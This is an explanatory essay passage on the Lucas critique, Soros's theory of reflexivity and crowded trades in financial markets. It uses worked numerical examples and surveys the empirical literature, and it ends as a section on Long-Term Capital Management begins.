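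These results are calculated from a model, not measured from what firms did, but they show how large the error could be and in which direction. Here the response amplifies the policy's effect, making it much larger than the older method predicts. This differs from a common summary of the critique, which says that the public will see through a policy and defeat it.

### The Phillips curve

In past data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. The major models of the time implied that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting more inflation. *Lucas Critique* (Ljungqvist, 2018) treats this inference as the classic example of the mistake that the critique describes.

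Lucas showed how the relationship could be real and still be useless as a policy option. He imagined sellers in many separate markets. Each sees the price of its own goods but not the general price level. A rise in its own price might mean that its goods have become more valuable compared with others, in which case it should produce more. Or all prices might be rising together, in which case it has no reason to. The seller has to guess, and its best guess attributes to its own market a share

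w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

of any unexpected price rise. Here τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what sellers expected. Averaged over all the markets, this gives

output = normal output + h × w × (inflation − expected inflation),

where h measures how strongly sellers respond when they think their own goods have become more valuable.

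Suppose that h is 1 and the two variances are equal, so that w is one half, and that inflation has averaged 2%, which is what sellers expect. Output is then 1% above normal in years with 4% inflation and 1% below normal in years with none. An economist who plots many such years finds a dependable line, with half a percent more output for each extra point of inflation. A government that assumes this relationship will hold might choose 6% inflation every year, hoping to keep output 2% above normal. Once sellers expect 6%, inflation minus expected inflation is zero, and output returns to normal while inflation stays at 6%.

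The slope can also change. If the new policy also makes the general price level less predictable, sellers learn to attribute less of any price rise to their own market. Tripling σ² cuts w from one half to one quarter, so even an inflation surprise has only half its former effect.

Economists had tried to test for a permanent trade-off by including past inflation in their equations and adding up the effects of current and past inflation. Lucas showed that this could mislead them too. If 60% of each year's inflation tends to carry over into the next, the sum in the example is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2. The economist would conclude that each point of permanent inflation permanently raises output by 0.2%, when it doesn't raise output at all.

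### Earlier warnings and related laws

Lucas said that little in his paper was new. He traced its view of forecasting to the economist Frank Knight's work of 1921, and noted that Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen had anticipated most of his criticisms. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, go back to Ragnar Frisch, who in 1938 called an equation autonomous if it would stay the same when other parts of the economy changed. Frisch thought that Tinbergen's pioneering model contained few such equations.

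Trygve Haavelmo used a car to explain the idea in 1944. Someone who records the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed on a flat, dry road may find a very exact relationship between them, but it will fail as soon as some part of the engine changes. Marschak also saw that policies could change an economy's structure, but he and Tinbergen thought this would happen rarely. Lucas thought it was more common, and he explained it by people's expectations.

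Two sayings from the 1970s resemble the critique. Goodhart's law, from the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities try to use it for control. For example, if a central bank limits one measure of the money supply because it has moved with spending, banks may move their business into accounts that the measure excludes. Campbell's law, from the psychologist Donald Campbell, concerns indicators that people have a reason to corrupt. If a government rewards schools for their test scores, teachers may drill pupils for the test, and scores will rise faster than the pupils' knowledge.

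The Lucas critique applies even without a target or a corrupted measure. Firms that hurry to claim a tax credit are not gaming any statistic, and investment figures still measure investment. The critique is also more specific, because it traces the problem to the decisions that determine θ. This suggests a repair, which is to model how those decisions depend on the policy.

### How much the parameters move

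Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected all the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. A later meta-analysis, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), found that empirical support for the critique disappeared once it discounted models with questionable specifications.

The usual way to test the critique is to check whether the equation for people's behavior changed when policy did. Olivier Blanchard did this for the sharp tightening of US monetary policy under Paul Volcker, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in 1979. As Goutsmedt and colleagues describe, he took a Phillips curve from a model estimated in 1978 and added the later years one at a time. Its parameters hardly moved, at least until 1982, but the equation linking short-term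 and long-term interest rates did shift. This pattern is plausible because bond traders watch the Federal Reserve for a living, unlike most people who negotiate wages.

Bennett McCallum objected to such tests, arguing that people may not have believed the Federal Reserve would keep its policy tight and so would have had little reason to change their behavior. That could well be true of 1980, but the objection makes the critique harder to test. Unless someone measures people's beliefs separately, a defender of the critique can explain any stable parameter by saying the public was not convinced.

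A parameter may also look stable because the test is too weak to detect a change. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which the critique mattered and found that a standard test could not detect it in small samples.

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, asked how much a model's parameters should shift if Lucas is right. He simulated economies in which people have rational expectations and learn of each new policy rule as soon as it takes effect. Each simulation covered 30 years under one rule and 30 years under another, using rules that economists had estimated for the Federal Reserve's policy before and after about 1980. By one of these estimates, the Fed raised its interest rate by 0.81 points for each point of inflation in the earlier period and by 1.53 points in the later one. Rudebusch increased both numbers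 because the earlier rule would have made his economies unstable. He then fitted a model with no explicit expectations to the simulated data and tested whether its parameters had changed.

The changes were built into the simulations, but Rudebusch's test rarely detected them. The test, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time, detected the change in about 6% of samples in the median case and in 16% at most. The shifts were also too small to matter much economically. When he roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose to 45%. In most of these simulations, the critique is correct but has little practical effect. Rudebusch adds that this might not hold for policies outside historical experience, which are often the ones a government most wants a model to evaluate.

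Lubik and Surico found a flaw in tests of this kind, which assume that an equation's random errors are equally large before and after the policy change. If the new policy also makes the economy less volatile, the test loses much of its power. They simulated a switch to a rule that controlled inflation firmly from one so weak that people's expectations could themselves destabilize the economy. The ordinary test detected shifts in the output and inflation equations no more than 10% of the time, and correcting for the change in the size of the errors raised the detection rates about fivefold. With a similar correction, they found that the critique also mattered in actual US data.

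Much of the disagreement is about what Federal Reserve policy was like in the 1970s. Rudebusch strengthened the early rules, which excluded the kind of weak policy that Lubik and Surico simulated. When they simulated a switch between two firm rules, their correction made much less difference. So a large enough change in policy can move the parameters, and the ordinary tests would often miss it, but the evidence does not show that parameters always move a lot.

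### Small and large changes in policy

Christopher Sims questioned whether governments often change policy in the way Lucas imagined. In Lucas's comparisons, one permanent rule replaces another, and nobody saw the change coming or doubts that it will last. Sims thought that people instead assign probabilities to a range of policies, so what looks like a new rule may be one they already considered possible. If so, past data would already reflect how people behave when policy moves within that range. According to Sergi's *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, Sims also thought that true changes of rule were a very small part of actual policymaking.

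Eric Leeper and Tao Zha call a policy intervention "modest" if it does not noticeably change people's beliefs about what kind of policy they are living under. A surprise quarter-point rise in interest rates would usually qualify, while abandoning an inflation target would not. A model with fixed parameters may predict the effects of the rate rise well enough but be badly wrong about the effects of abandoning the target.

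The distinction is useful, but whether a change is modest depends on more than its size. A small tax increase can alter expectations greatly if the government had promised never to raise taxes.

### The dispute over stagflation

During the 1970s, inflation and unemployment in the United States rose together, which the old Phillips curve did not predict. Lucas and Sargent described this as a huge failure of the existing models. They argued that the models had encouraged inflationary policies, people had come to expect inflation, and the trade-off between inflation and unemployment had disappeared.

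The Keynesian economists who built the models mostly blamed oil and food prices. As Goutsmedt and colleagues recount, Lawrence Klein showed that his model produced rising inflation and unemployment together when he added a jump in food or fuel prices. Otto Eckstein tested six explanations for 1969 to 1974 in another large model, including changes in monetary policy, price controls and a weaker dollar. Only the energy crisis reproduced the rise in both inflation and unemployment.

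In a 1982 letter to Stanley Fischer, Lucas separated two questions: whether shifting parameters are a serious problem for evaluating policy, and whether they caused most of the forecast errors of the 1970s. The Keynesians' evidence on oil prices mainly addresses the second question, where it is strong. It does not show that a government could have permanently lowered unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

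Alan Blinder, another Keynesian, argued that the models fit the 1970s well once they included both supply shocks and expected inflation. He thereby conceded part of Lucas's argument, because Lucas's Phillips curve example depends on expected inflation. But Blinder also estimated equations for inflation from 1955 to 1987 and found no significant change in how past inflation affected current inflation. This suggests that people still formed their expectations in much the same way, even though inflation had changed a lot.

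### Whether "deep" parameters stay fixed

Many economists responded to the critique by building models from "deep" parameters, which describe people's tastes and the available technology. One such parameter measures how much people prefer income now to income next year. The argument is that a central bank can change the interest rate but not this preference.

Sergi traces how Finn Kydland and Prescott came to treat such parameters as policy-invariant by assumption. Yet Lucas and Sargent had written in 1979 that whether a model's structure would survive a change in policy was an empirical question, not a theoretical one. In *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) tested models used for monetary policy and found that some forward-looking ones might be less stable than older-style models that fit the data better. Rudebusch lists other models with supposedly deep parameters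 that also failed stability tests.

Modelers sometimes treat parameters as fixed when they depend on circumstances. A popular model of pricing assumes that each firm has a fixed chance of changing its prices in any period. This may work while inflation stays between 1% and 3%, but a restaurant that reprints its menu once a year will do so far more often if inflation reaches 50%. Charles Plosser, who helped develop the Kydland–Prescott approach, has criticized newer models for this and wants firmer foundations for such features.

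Glasner objects more broadly that economists estimate deep parameters by assuming that the economy is in equilibrium, with everyone's plans compatible. If the economy was closer to equilibrium in the years that supplied the data than in the years they want to predict, the estimates will be misleading. David Hendry and John Muellbauer, whom Sergi quotes, argue that deriving an equation from optimizing behavior does not guarantee that it will hold after a policy change, and that an equation without such a derivation may still hold. They seem right, since the derivation gives a reason to expect stability but economists still have to test for it.

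### Policy comparisons without deep parameters

*What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf, 2023) offers another way to compare policies. The method applies if a central bank's rule affects households' and firms' decisions only through the interest rates they expect. Economists first estimate from past data how the economy responded when the bank surprised people with a change in the current rate or with news about future rates. They can then combine these surprises to reproduce the path of rates people would expect under a new rule, and add up the effects.

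The method allows for changes in people's expectations because the past responses already include reactions to news about policy. It does not need a full list of deep parameters, but it does need the economy to respond roughly in proportion to the size of each surprise. An exact answer also requires evidence on news about rates at many future dates. The historical record contains only a few kinds of usable surprise, so in practice the answer is usually approximate. McKay and Wolf, in later work with Tomás Caravello, used economic models to help fill in the missing responses.

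The assumption that people care only about the expected path also excludes some cases, including Lucas's own sellers, whose interpretation of a price rise depends on how erratic inflation usually is. Two rules could lead them to expect the same inflation next year and still give them different values of w.

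## Soros's theory of reflexivity in markets

George Soros rejects the assumption of rational expectations in Lucas's models. In *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), he argued that investors' mistakes can change the earnings and debts that market prices are supposed to reflect, so a mistaken belief can look true for years.

Soros studied under Popper, who named the "Oedipus effect", and developed the theory while working in financial markets. Academic economists largely ignored it until the financial crisis of 2008. In 2013 the *Journal of Economic Methodology* published a special issue on it, in which Soros restated the theory and economists and philosophers responded.

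### Fallibility and the two functions of thinking

Soros begins with fallibility, the idea that participants in a situation never understand it perfectly. They can know individual facts, but their overall view is biased, inconsistent or both. Reflexivity arises when they act on these views and thereby change the situation.

Thinking therefore has two functions. In the cognitive function, people try to understand the world, and causation runs from the world to the mind. In the manipulative function, they try to change the world, and causation runs the other way. As equations,

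view = f(situation),

situation = g(view).

If only the first equation applied, people could in principle learn the truth. For example, someone who thinks it is raining can check by looking out of the window, and the belief does not affect the weather. When both equations apply, each one's input depends on the other's output. Soros's example is the statement "I love you", which may change how the other person behaves, and that behavior may change whether the speaker still means it.

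Two equations like these can have a solution, which corresponds to a self-consistent forecast. Soros accepts that views and facts could match in this way, but he regards it as an extreme case. In his account, views and events influence each other without either fully determining the other, so each keeps changing in response to the other.

Soros calls the combination of fallibility and reflexivity the human uncertainty principle. It concerns uncertainty in Frank Knight's sense, where the probabilities are unknown, as opposed to risk, where they are known. Soros accepts that a lot of human error is ordinary risk. For example, insurers can predict the number of road accidents quite well, even though each one involves a mistake.

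### How a high share price can raise earnings

According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices accurately reflect all available information about what assets are worth. Soros (2009) objected in *Financial Markets* that this gives prices a purely passive role. He thinks they can also change what the assets are worth, most often through borrowing or the sale of new shares.

Soros's original example was the late-1960s boom in conglomerates, companies that own many different businesses. Suppose a conglomerate with 10 million shares earns $10 million a year, or $1 per share. Investors expect fast growth, so they pay $30 a share, or 30 times earnings. A manufacturer also earns $10 million, but investors expect less growth from it and value it at only 10 times earnings, or $100 million.

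The conglomerate buys the manufacturer with 3.33 million new shares, worth $30 each. The combined company earns $20 million on 13.33 million shares, or $1.50 per share, which is 50% more than before, though neither business has improved. If investors take this as proof of good management and keep paying 30 times earnings, the share price rises to $45, and the conglomerate's next acquisition takes fewer shares for each dollar of earnings it buys.

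| Year | Earnings bought | Total earnings | Shares | Earnings per share | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | $10m | 10.0m | $1.00 | $30.00 |
| 1 | $10m | $20m | 13.3m | $1.50 | $45.00 |
| 2 | $20m | $40m | 17.8m | $2.25 | $67.50 |
| 3 | $40m | $80m | 23.7m | $3.38 | $101.25 |

As the second column shows, the conglomerate has to buy twice as much each year to keep growing at 50%. If it can find only $40 million of earnings to buy in year 4, instead of $80 million, growth falls to 29%. Investors who had paid for 50% growth may then decide that the shares are worth no more than the manufacturer's, at 10 times earnings, which would cut the price from about $130 to about $43. Acquisitions at 10 times earnings would then add nothing to earnings per share, so growth would stop once investors began to doubt it.

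According to Soros, the real boom turned when a conglomerate called Leasco failed to take over a large bank. After that, problems that managers had hidden came to light, and earnings collapsed. The president of another conglomerate, Ogden Corporation, told Soros, "I have no audience to play to."

According to Soros (1994) in *The Theory of Reflexivity*, the investors' error was to treat growth in earnings per share as if it did not depend on the sale of overpriced shares. The growth was real for the conglomerate's original shareholders. After the first deal in the example, they own 75% of a company earning $20 million, so their share of the earnings is $15 million instead of $10 million. The extra $5 million comes from the manufacturer's owners, who exchanged $10 million of earnings for a quarter of the combined $20 million. Total profits are unchanged, so in this case the high share price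 mostly moves earnings from one group of shareholders to another.

In a real estate boom, easier credit raises property values and reduces defaults, and banks respond by relaxing their lending standards further. They wrongly assume that the value of the collateral does not depend on how freely they lend. During the 1970s, international banks judged countries like Brazil by measures such as the ratio of debt to national income. Soros argues that the banks' own lending improved these ratios, which encouraged them to lend more until US interest rates rose and the boom ended in the crisis of 1982.

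A trend in a currency can reinforce itself even if traders make no mistake. If a currency falls, imports cost more and inflation rises, which may seem to justify the fall. Traders who follow the trend can be right to do so, and Soros thinks this is why floating exchange rates move in large waves that last for years.

### Stages of a boom and bust

Soros describes a bubble as a real trend combined with a misconception about it. The trend starts unnoticed, then investors recognize it and their buying strengthens it. If the trend survives a setback, investors become more confident than before, and their expectations move further from reality. Eventually many of them stop believing these expectations but keep buying, in what Soros calls the twilight period. When the trend reverses, prices fall much faster than they rose, partly because investors who borrowed have to sell.

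Well-informed investors do not necessarily stop a bubble from growing. Soros says that he rushes in to buy when he sees one forming, which is rational for him and makes the bubble bigger.

Soros does not think markets usually behave like this. Most of the time people notice and correct their errors, so prices fluctuate without moving far from reality. In his 1994 speech he said reflexivity matters because it occurs only intermittently, and that if it were present everywhere and always, it would be just another way of describing events. This narrows the theory considerably, and he admitted that his book had not made the point clearly enough.

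### Correct beliefs or shared mistakes

Soros and the rational expectations economists agree that beliefs affect prices but disagree about whether people's errors cancel out. John Muth argued that differences between people's forecasts hardly matter in the aggregate unless their errors are strongly correlated, and Soros thinks they often are.

Hommes (2013), in *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria*, asks which of them is right and answers partly with laboratory markets. In one experiment, by Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2006), in *Price Stability and Volatility in Markets with Positive and Negative Expectations Feedback*, six people repeatedly predicted a price that depended on their average prediction. Apart from small random shocks, the rule was one of these:

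amplifying: price = 60 + (20/21) × (average prediction − 60),

damping: price = 60 − (20/21) × (average prediction − 60).

The self-consistent forecast is 60 in both markets. If everyone predicts 30, the price in the amplifying market is 31.4, so the forecasts are nearly right. In the damping market the price is 88.6, so the error is obvious. Prices in the damping markets quickly settled at 60, while people in the amplifying markets tended to agree on a wrong price, and their shared forecast brought the actual price close to it.

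If everyone predicted the previous price, both markets would close the gap at the same slow pace, just under 5% a round, so the size of the feedback does not explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that people look for a better method when their predictions are wrong by almost 60, but not when they are wrong by 1.4.

In another experiment, groups of six people forecast the price of a stock for 50 periods. They knew the interest rate and the average dividend, which was enough to calculate that the stock was worth 60. In one group the price rose above 900, more than 15 times that value, before it hit a limit of 1,000 set by the experimenters and crashed. Groups that shared the market with computer traders that always predicted 60 had no bubble on this scale, though prices kept oscillating in some of them.

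Hommes also describes a model fitted to the US stock market from 1950 to 2012. Some investors in the model expect prices to return slowly to their fundamental value, while others expect any gap between the two to widen by 3.5% a quarter. Investors switch to whichever approach has recently made more money. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, those expecting the gap to widen became so influential that the estimated gap was temporarily self-reinforcing.

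This is good evidence that people can share a mistake for a long time when prices reward it, but not that prices can change the fundamentals, which is the more distinctive part of Soros's theory. Prices cannot affect dividends in the laboratory or in the fitted model, so neither has an equivalent of a conglomerate using its share price to raise its earnings. Soros criticizes behavioral economics for the same omission, saying that it studies how people misprice assets but not how the mispricing affects the underlying businesses.

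### Whether the theory is new

Soros often hears that his theory is obvious. He replies that this is true up to a point, but that economists have built their theories on assumptions that exclude reflexivity. He also thinks that people miss his claim that investors' bias can change the fundamentals. They summarize the theory as "psychology affects markets", which he agrees is trite.

A more serious version of the complaint is that economists can already explain the feedback loops Soros describes. Guala (2013) argues in *Reflexivity and Equilibria* that simple models with several equilibria, or with people who copy one another's choices, describe them well enough. But investors and theorists do not always know where the tipping points are. Similarly, *Reflexivity unpacked* breaks the theory into parts that other writers had already analyzed, such as self-reinforcing feedback. It adds that Soros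 largely ignores how shared stories and mental models help bubbles form.

Guala seems right about the tools. Soros says that rational expectations theory assumes a single correct set of expectations, but its models can have several, as in a bank run. They do assume that people reach one of the correct sets. Beinhocker (2013), in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*, uses this assumption to distinguish rational expectations from reflexivity. Rational expectations models include the two-way loop between beliefs and the world, but leave out the limits on what people inside the loop can learn.

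### Whether it applies only to people

Popper held that natural and social scientists should use the same method. Soros disagreed because people, unlike planets, can have opinions about the theories that describe them. He proposed that social science should have its own methods and standards.

Several contributors to the 2013 issue thought this claim was too strong. Notturno (2013), in *Soros and Popper*, doubted that reflexivity was unique to social science or needed a special method. Rosenberg (2013), in *Reflexivity, uncertainty and the unity of science*, started with predators and prey, which evolve in response to each other, and argued that adding intentions step by step doesn't change the nature of the process. Rosenberg took this as support for Soros's view of the economy, but not for a separate method for social science.

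In a postscript, Soros largely conceded the point. He accepted Beinhocker's view that systems lie on a spectrum from simple physical systems to human societies, and said that his proposed separation could do more harm than good in the long term. This concession doesn't undermine his account of markets, which never depended on markets being unique.

### Attempts to make it precise

Beinhocker argues that a reflexive system needs agents that have goals, perceive their surroundings, and act on them using an internal model of how the world works. A thermostat meets these conditions but is not reflexive, because its rule never changes. In a reflexive system the agents also revise their models, and the system is complex enough that they often revise them badly. Beinhocker counts a bacterium swimming toward sugar as reflexive, but a single bacterium does not seem to meet his requirement that many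 different agents interact.

In *Soros's Reflexivity Concept in a Complex World*, Davis (2013) distinguishes two kinds of feedback. Acting on a belief changes the world it is about, and it also teaches people something about their own motives. An investor who loses heavily in a crash may learn both that the price was too high and that they tolerate risk much less than they expected. In standard models, people can update their beliefs about the world, but their preferences are usually fixed, so Davis thinks a full account would have to combine the two feedbacks.

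Frydman and Goldberg (2013), in *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory*, call for mathematical models that allow for Knightian uncertainty. Their earlier *Change and Expectations in Macroeconomic Models* (2012) explains that most economic models are "fully predetermined", meaning that they specify every possible change and its probability in advance. This includes models in which the economy jumps between regimes, since the modeler lists the regimes and the odds of each jump in advance. Frydman and Goldberg instead use qualitative regularities that start and stop applying at times nobody can fully foresee. They report that such a model explains swings in exchange rates significantly better than competing rational expectations models.

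Because of this flexibility, a failed prediction proves less. If investors usually revise their forecasts gradually but may stop doing so at any time, a defender can explain a bad prediction by saying that investors had stopped.

The sympathy these papers show for Soros's theory should also carry slightly less weight because Soros had pledged $50 million to the Institute for New Economic Thinking, which supported both Beinhocker's work and Frydman and Goldberg's. Soros acknowledged the potential conflict of interest and said the institute would encourage alternatives to his theory.

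### What would count against it

In his 2009 lecture Soros said of the efficient market hypothesis, "If that theory is valid, mine is false", but by the end he conceded that, strictly speaking, neither could be falsified by Popper's standards. For example, he had expected the emerging-market crisis of 1997–98 to end a decades-long expansion of credit, which he called a super-bubble. When it didn't, he reclassified the crisis as a test that the bubble had survived. Since his theory cannot predict which tests a bubble will survive, it is consistent with a boom either continuing or ending.

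Beinhocker replies that a theory can be testable without forecasting the future. Darwin could not forecast which species would evolve, but he predicted that very old rocks would contain fossils, and researchers found them about a century later. Beinhocker thinks Soros makes predictions of this kind, including the stages of a bubble. Beinhocker also points out that extreme price movements are much more common than a simple random walk would imply. These movements give Soros's theory only limited support, because many other theories also account for them, and prices could jump simply because important news arrives in bursts.

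The stages are also a weak test, because Soros says that real bubbles rarely follow them exactly, since other processes interfere, and that currencies lack the slow rise and sudden fall. Cross, Hutchinson and colleagues argue in *Reflections on Soros* (2013) that investors face a related difficulty in learning from their failures, because a prediction rests on several assumptions and its failure does not show which of them was wrong.

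The individual mechanisms are easier to test. For the conglomerates, a researcher could take each company's reported growth and subtract the part that came from acquisitions paid for with shares. If most of the growth remained, Soros would be wrong about what drove the boom. A broader test would compare companies whose share prices moved for reasons unrelated to their business, such as a large fund having to sell its holdings to repay its investors, with similar companies whose prices had not moved. If both groups went on to borrow, invest and earn the same amounts, in booms as well as in quiet years, then share prices would not have the effect on businesses that Soros claims.

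## Crowded trades and models that many investors share

A crowded trade is a position that many investors hold at once, so that their combined buying and selling moves its price. Suppose investors notice that shares in small companies tend to rise in January. If enough of them buy in December to profit from this, the rise comes in December and the January pattern fades.

A trade becomes less profitable as more people discover it, which is a damping response. Crowding can also spread losses, because a fund that has to sell pushes down the prices of assets that other funds also hold, and those funds may then have to sell too. Neither effect requires share prices to change the earnings of the underlying businesses, as Soros's loop does.

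### Returns after publication

The date of an academic paper gives a rough idea of when many investors learned about a pattern. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used such dates to study 97 predictors from 80 papers. A predictor is a fact about a company, such as its size or the recent rise in its share price, that helped to predict returns in past data. For each one, they simulated buying the fifth of US shares that should do best according to the original paper and selling short the fifth that should do worst. (Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which pays off if the price falls.)

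These portfolios earned an average of 0.58% a month over the years the original papers covered. Returns were 26% lower than that between the end of those years and publication, and 58% lower after publication. An investor who expected the original average to continue after publication would have overestimated returns by a factor of about 2.4.

The gap before publication, which averaged 56 months, helps separate luck from crowding. Researchers who search through enough data will find some patterns that arose by chance. These should vanish as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone publishes them. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as the most luck could explain, since some traders may have acted on early drafts. That leaves at least 32 percentage points for publication.

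Returns could also have fallen because trading became cheaper over the decades. To check this, McLean and Pontiff compared predictors within the same month, which removes the effect of anything that lowers all the returns together. The fall after publication was still 53%.

They also found more direct signs of crowding. After a predictor was published, trading in the relevant shares increased, and short sellers concentrated more on the shares with low predicted returns. The returns of a portfolio based on the predictor also began to move more closely with those of other published predictors and less closely with those of predictors not yet published, as one would expect if the same investors were trading on many published papers. These investors did not eliminate the returns, which stayed higher where the shares were hard to trade or had erratic prices.

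The exact percentages depend on the sample. In McLean and Pontiff's 2013 draft, which covered 82 predictors, the falls were about 10% and 35%. The difference between them changed less than either fall did, from 25 points in the draft to 32 in the final version.

### How much of the fall is luck

When McLean and Pontiff reconstructed the 97 predictors, 12 were weak even in the years the original studies covered, in some cases because the two researchers lacked the original data. Leaving these 12 out barely changed the results, so failed replications do not explain the fall.

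Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) pose a more serious challenge in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*. They searched about 29,000 ratios from company accounts for those with a t-statistic above 2, with no theory about why a ratio should matter. A t-statistic compares an average return with its margin of error, and researchers often treat a value above 2 as unlikely to be luck. But even if all the ratios were useless, around 1,300 would pass this test by luck. The selected ratios still kept 51% of their returns after the original sample period, close to the 53% kept by about 200 published predictors.

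Returns fall by about half even for patterns that a computer found by blindly searching company accounts. This makes it harder to attribute the fall to publication, but it does not rule out crowding, because traders can run the same kind of search. Chen and colleagues found that the strongest ratios in data from 1963 to 1980 involved ideas that academics published much later, such as betting against companies that invest heavily. Chance patterns would have faded right after 1980, but on average these ratios lost none of their returns between 1981 and 2004. After 2004, their returns were only 40% as large as in the original years.

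*Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) puts more weight on luck. Across 72 patterns, measures of how easily investors could trade on them explained little of the decline. The main predictor was publication date, and newer patterns did worse. The paper links this to newer patterns being more complicated, and so more likely to fit noise, but calls the evidence only suggestive. A later date could also mean that more funds were ready to trade on a pattern as soon as it was published.

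*Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) instead attributes the later decline to real changes in the returns that investors could expect. Returns due to luck should disappear as soon as the original years end, but 74% of the return remained just after them. This argument seems stronger. Luck probably explains less than half of the total fall, although the publication effect could well be smaller than 32 points if traders would have found many of the patterns anyway.

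### The minority game

In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang reduced this kind of competition to a game. An odd number of players each choose side A or side B, and everyone in the minority wins a point. The players know only which side won in each of the last few rounds.

A strategy specifies a choice for every possible recent history. With a memory of three rounds, there are 8 possible histories and so 2⁸ = 256 strategies. Each player receives a few strategies at random, tracks how well each would have done, and plays the one with the best score. So all the players are fitting models to a record that their combined choices produce.

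Suppose a group of players always chooses A. The others soon notice that they win less often on A and move toward B, until B is no better. Any advantage that players can find in past results similarly disappears once others act on it. In Challet and Zhang's simulations, the average scores of all the strategies converged over time. Some players still did better than others, but this depended on when they used their strategies and which other strategies they had, not on any strategy being good in itself.

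With 1,001 players, at most 500 can win a round. The number of players on each side swung around half the total, and larger swings meant fewer winners. The swings were smaller when players could remember 10 rounds instead of 6. *How To Attain Maximum Profit In Minority Game?* later reported that players do better than by choosing at random when 2^(M+1) is close to N × S, where M is the number of rounds they remember, N is the number of players and S is the number of strategies per player. For 1,001 players with two strategies each, that means a memory of 10 rounds, since 2¹¹ = 2,048 is close to 2,002. *Evolution in Minority Games I* explains that if memories are too short for the number of players, the record of past rounds contains nothing that the strategies can use to predict the next winning side.

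Challet and Zhang also tried periodically replacing the worst player with a copy of the best. When they changed one of the copy's strategies at random, the swings shrank and the average player did better. When the copies were exact, the population eventually consisted of clones of one successful player, and the swings became enormous. The model that had worked for that player stopped working once everyone used it.

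The game omits prices, borrowing and bankruptcy. It also always rewards the minority, whereas investors who buy with the crowd in a real boom can make money for years.

### How borrowing spreads losses

Suppose a fund owns assets worth 100, bought with 90 of borrowed money and 10 of its own (its equity). Its leverage, which is assets divided by equity, is 10, the most its lenders allow. If the assets lose 2%, they are worth 98, and the fund's equity falls to 8 because it still owes 90. With equity of 8 it can hold only 80 in assets, so it has to sell 18.

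A fund that keeps its leverage at L must sell L − 1 in assets for every 1 it loses. A fund with equity of 50 and assets of 100 would also lose 2, but would need to sell only 2.

Now suppose that every 18 of sales lowers the price by 0.1%. If ten identical funds each sell 18, the price falls by a further 1%. Each fund now holds 80, so it loses another 0.8 and has to sell another 7.2, and so on. The table shows where this process ends if every fund keeps selling and no bargain hunters arrive.

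| Identical funds | Total sold in the first round | Final fall in price | Equity left in each fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2.1% | 7.9 |
| 10 | 180 | 3.6% | 6.8 |
| 20 | 360 | 7.4% | 4.3 |
| 40 | 720 | 19.4% | 0.5 |

The initial shock and each fund's leverage are the same in every row, so a risk manager who looked only at one fund's accounts could not tell whether a 2% shock would cost the fund a fifth of its equity or nearly all of it.

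### Endogenous risk

In *Endogenous Risk* (2002), Danielsson and Shin use the title term to mean risk from shocks that a system itself generates and amplifies. They compare exogenous risk to roulette, where nobody's bet affects the wheel, and endogenous risk to poker, where the outcome depends on what the other players do.

Their main illustration is London's Millennium Bridge, which opened in June 2000 and swayed so badly that it had to close for over 18 months. When a bridge moves sideways, everyone on it adjusts their footing at the same moment, which makes it move more. This can bring people into step, which seems very unlikely if they are walking at random. In later tests the movement grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, and ten more made it grow sharply, so measurements taken with 100 people would have given little warning.

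Data from calm markets are misleading because they contain few examples of everyone selling at once. When investors hold different positions, their trades tend to offset one another, so treating price movements as exogenous does little harm.

A calm period can also make a later crash worse. Suppose a bank will accept a loss of $10 million on a bad day. If prices fall 2% on a bad day in its recent data, it can hold $500 million of shares. After a quiet year in which a bad day means a fall of 1%, it can hold $1 billion, so it has the most to sell when measured risk is lowest. When 2% days return, it has to sell half of its shares, and other banks with similar data and rules have to sell at the same time.

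Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, express this as a fixed point. How risky people think the market is determines how they trade, and their trades determine how risky it actually is. In equilibrium, perceived and actual risk match. A risk model that many banks use can therefore change the risk it is supposed to measure.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

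Selling can cause more selling even when investors have not borrowed. In the 1980s, many large investors tried to limit their losses with portfolio insurance, which meant selling shares as prices fell and buying them back as prices rose. This imitated a put option, a contract that guarantees its owner a minimum selling price. The method works for one investor who can always find a buyer, but it may not work when many investors follow the same rules.

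Danielsson and Shin report that investors managed about $100 billion, or around 3% of the market's value, under formal programs of this kind. Between Wednesday, October 14, and Friday, October 16, 1987, share prices fell by about 10%. Under the programs' rules, the investors should have sold around $12 billion, but they had sold only about $4 billion, partly because many adjusted their holdings just once a day. They still had about $8 billion to sell when trading opened on Monday, October 19. US share prices fell by more than 20% that day.

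The official US inquiry, the Brady Commission, attributed the size and speed of the fall partly to these techniques. The 3% figure probably understates the pressure to sell, since many other investors had informal rules for selling when prices fell. Those informal rules also make it hard to say how much of the crash the formal programs caused.

### Long-Term Capital Management in 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated fund for wealthy investors and institutions. It bet on small price differences. For example, older US government bonds usually pay slightly more than newly issued ones because they are harder to sell. LTCM bought the older bonds, sold the newer ones short, and waited for the gap to narrow. The profit on each bond was tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily.

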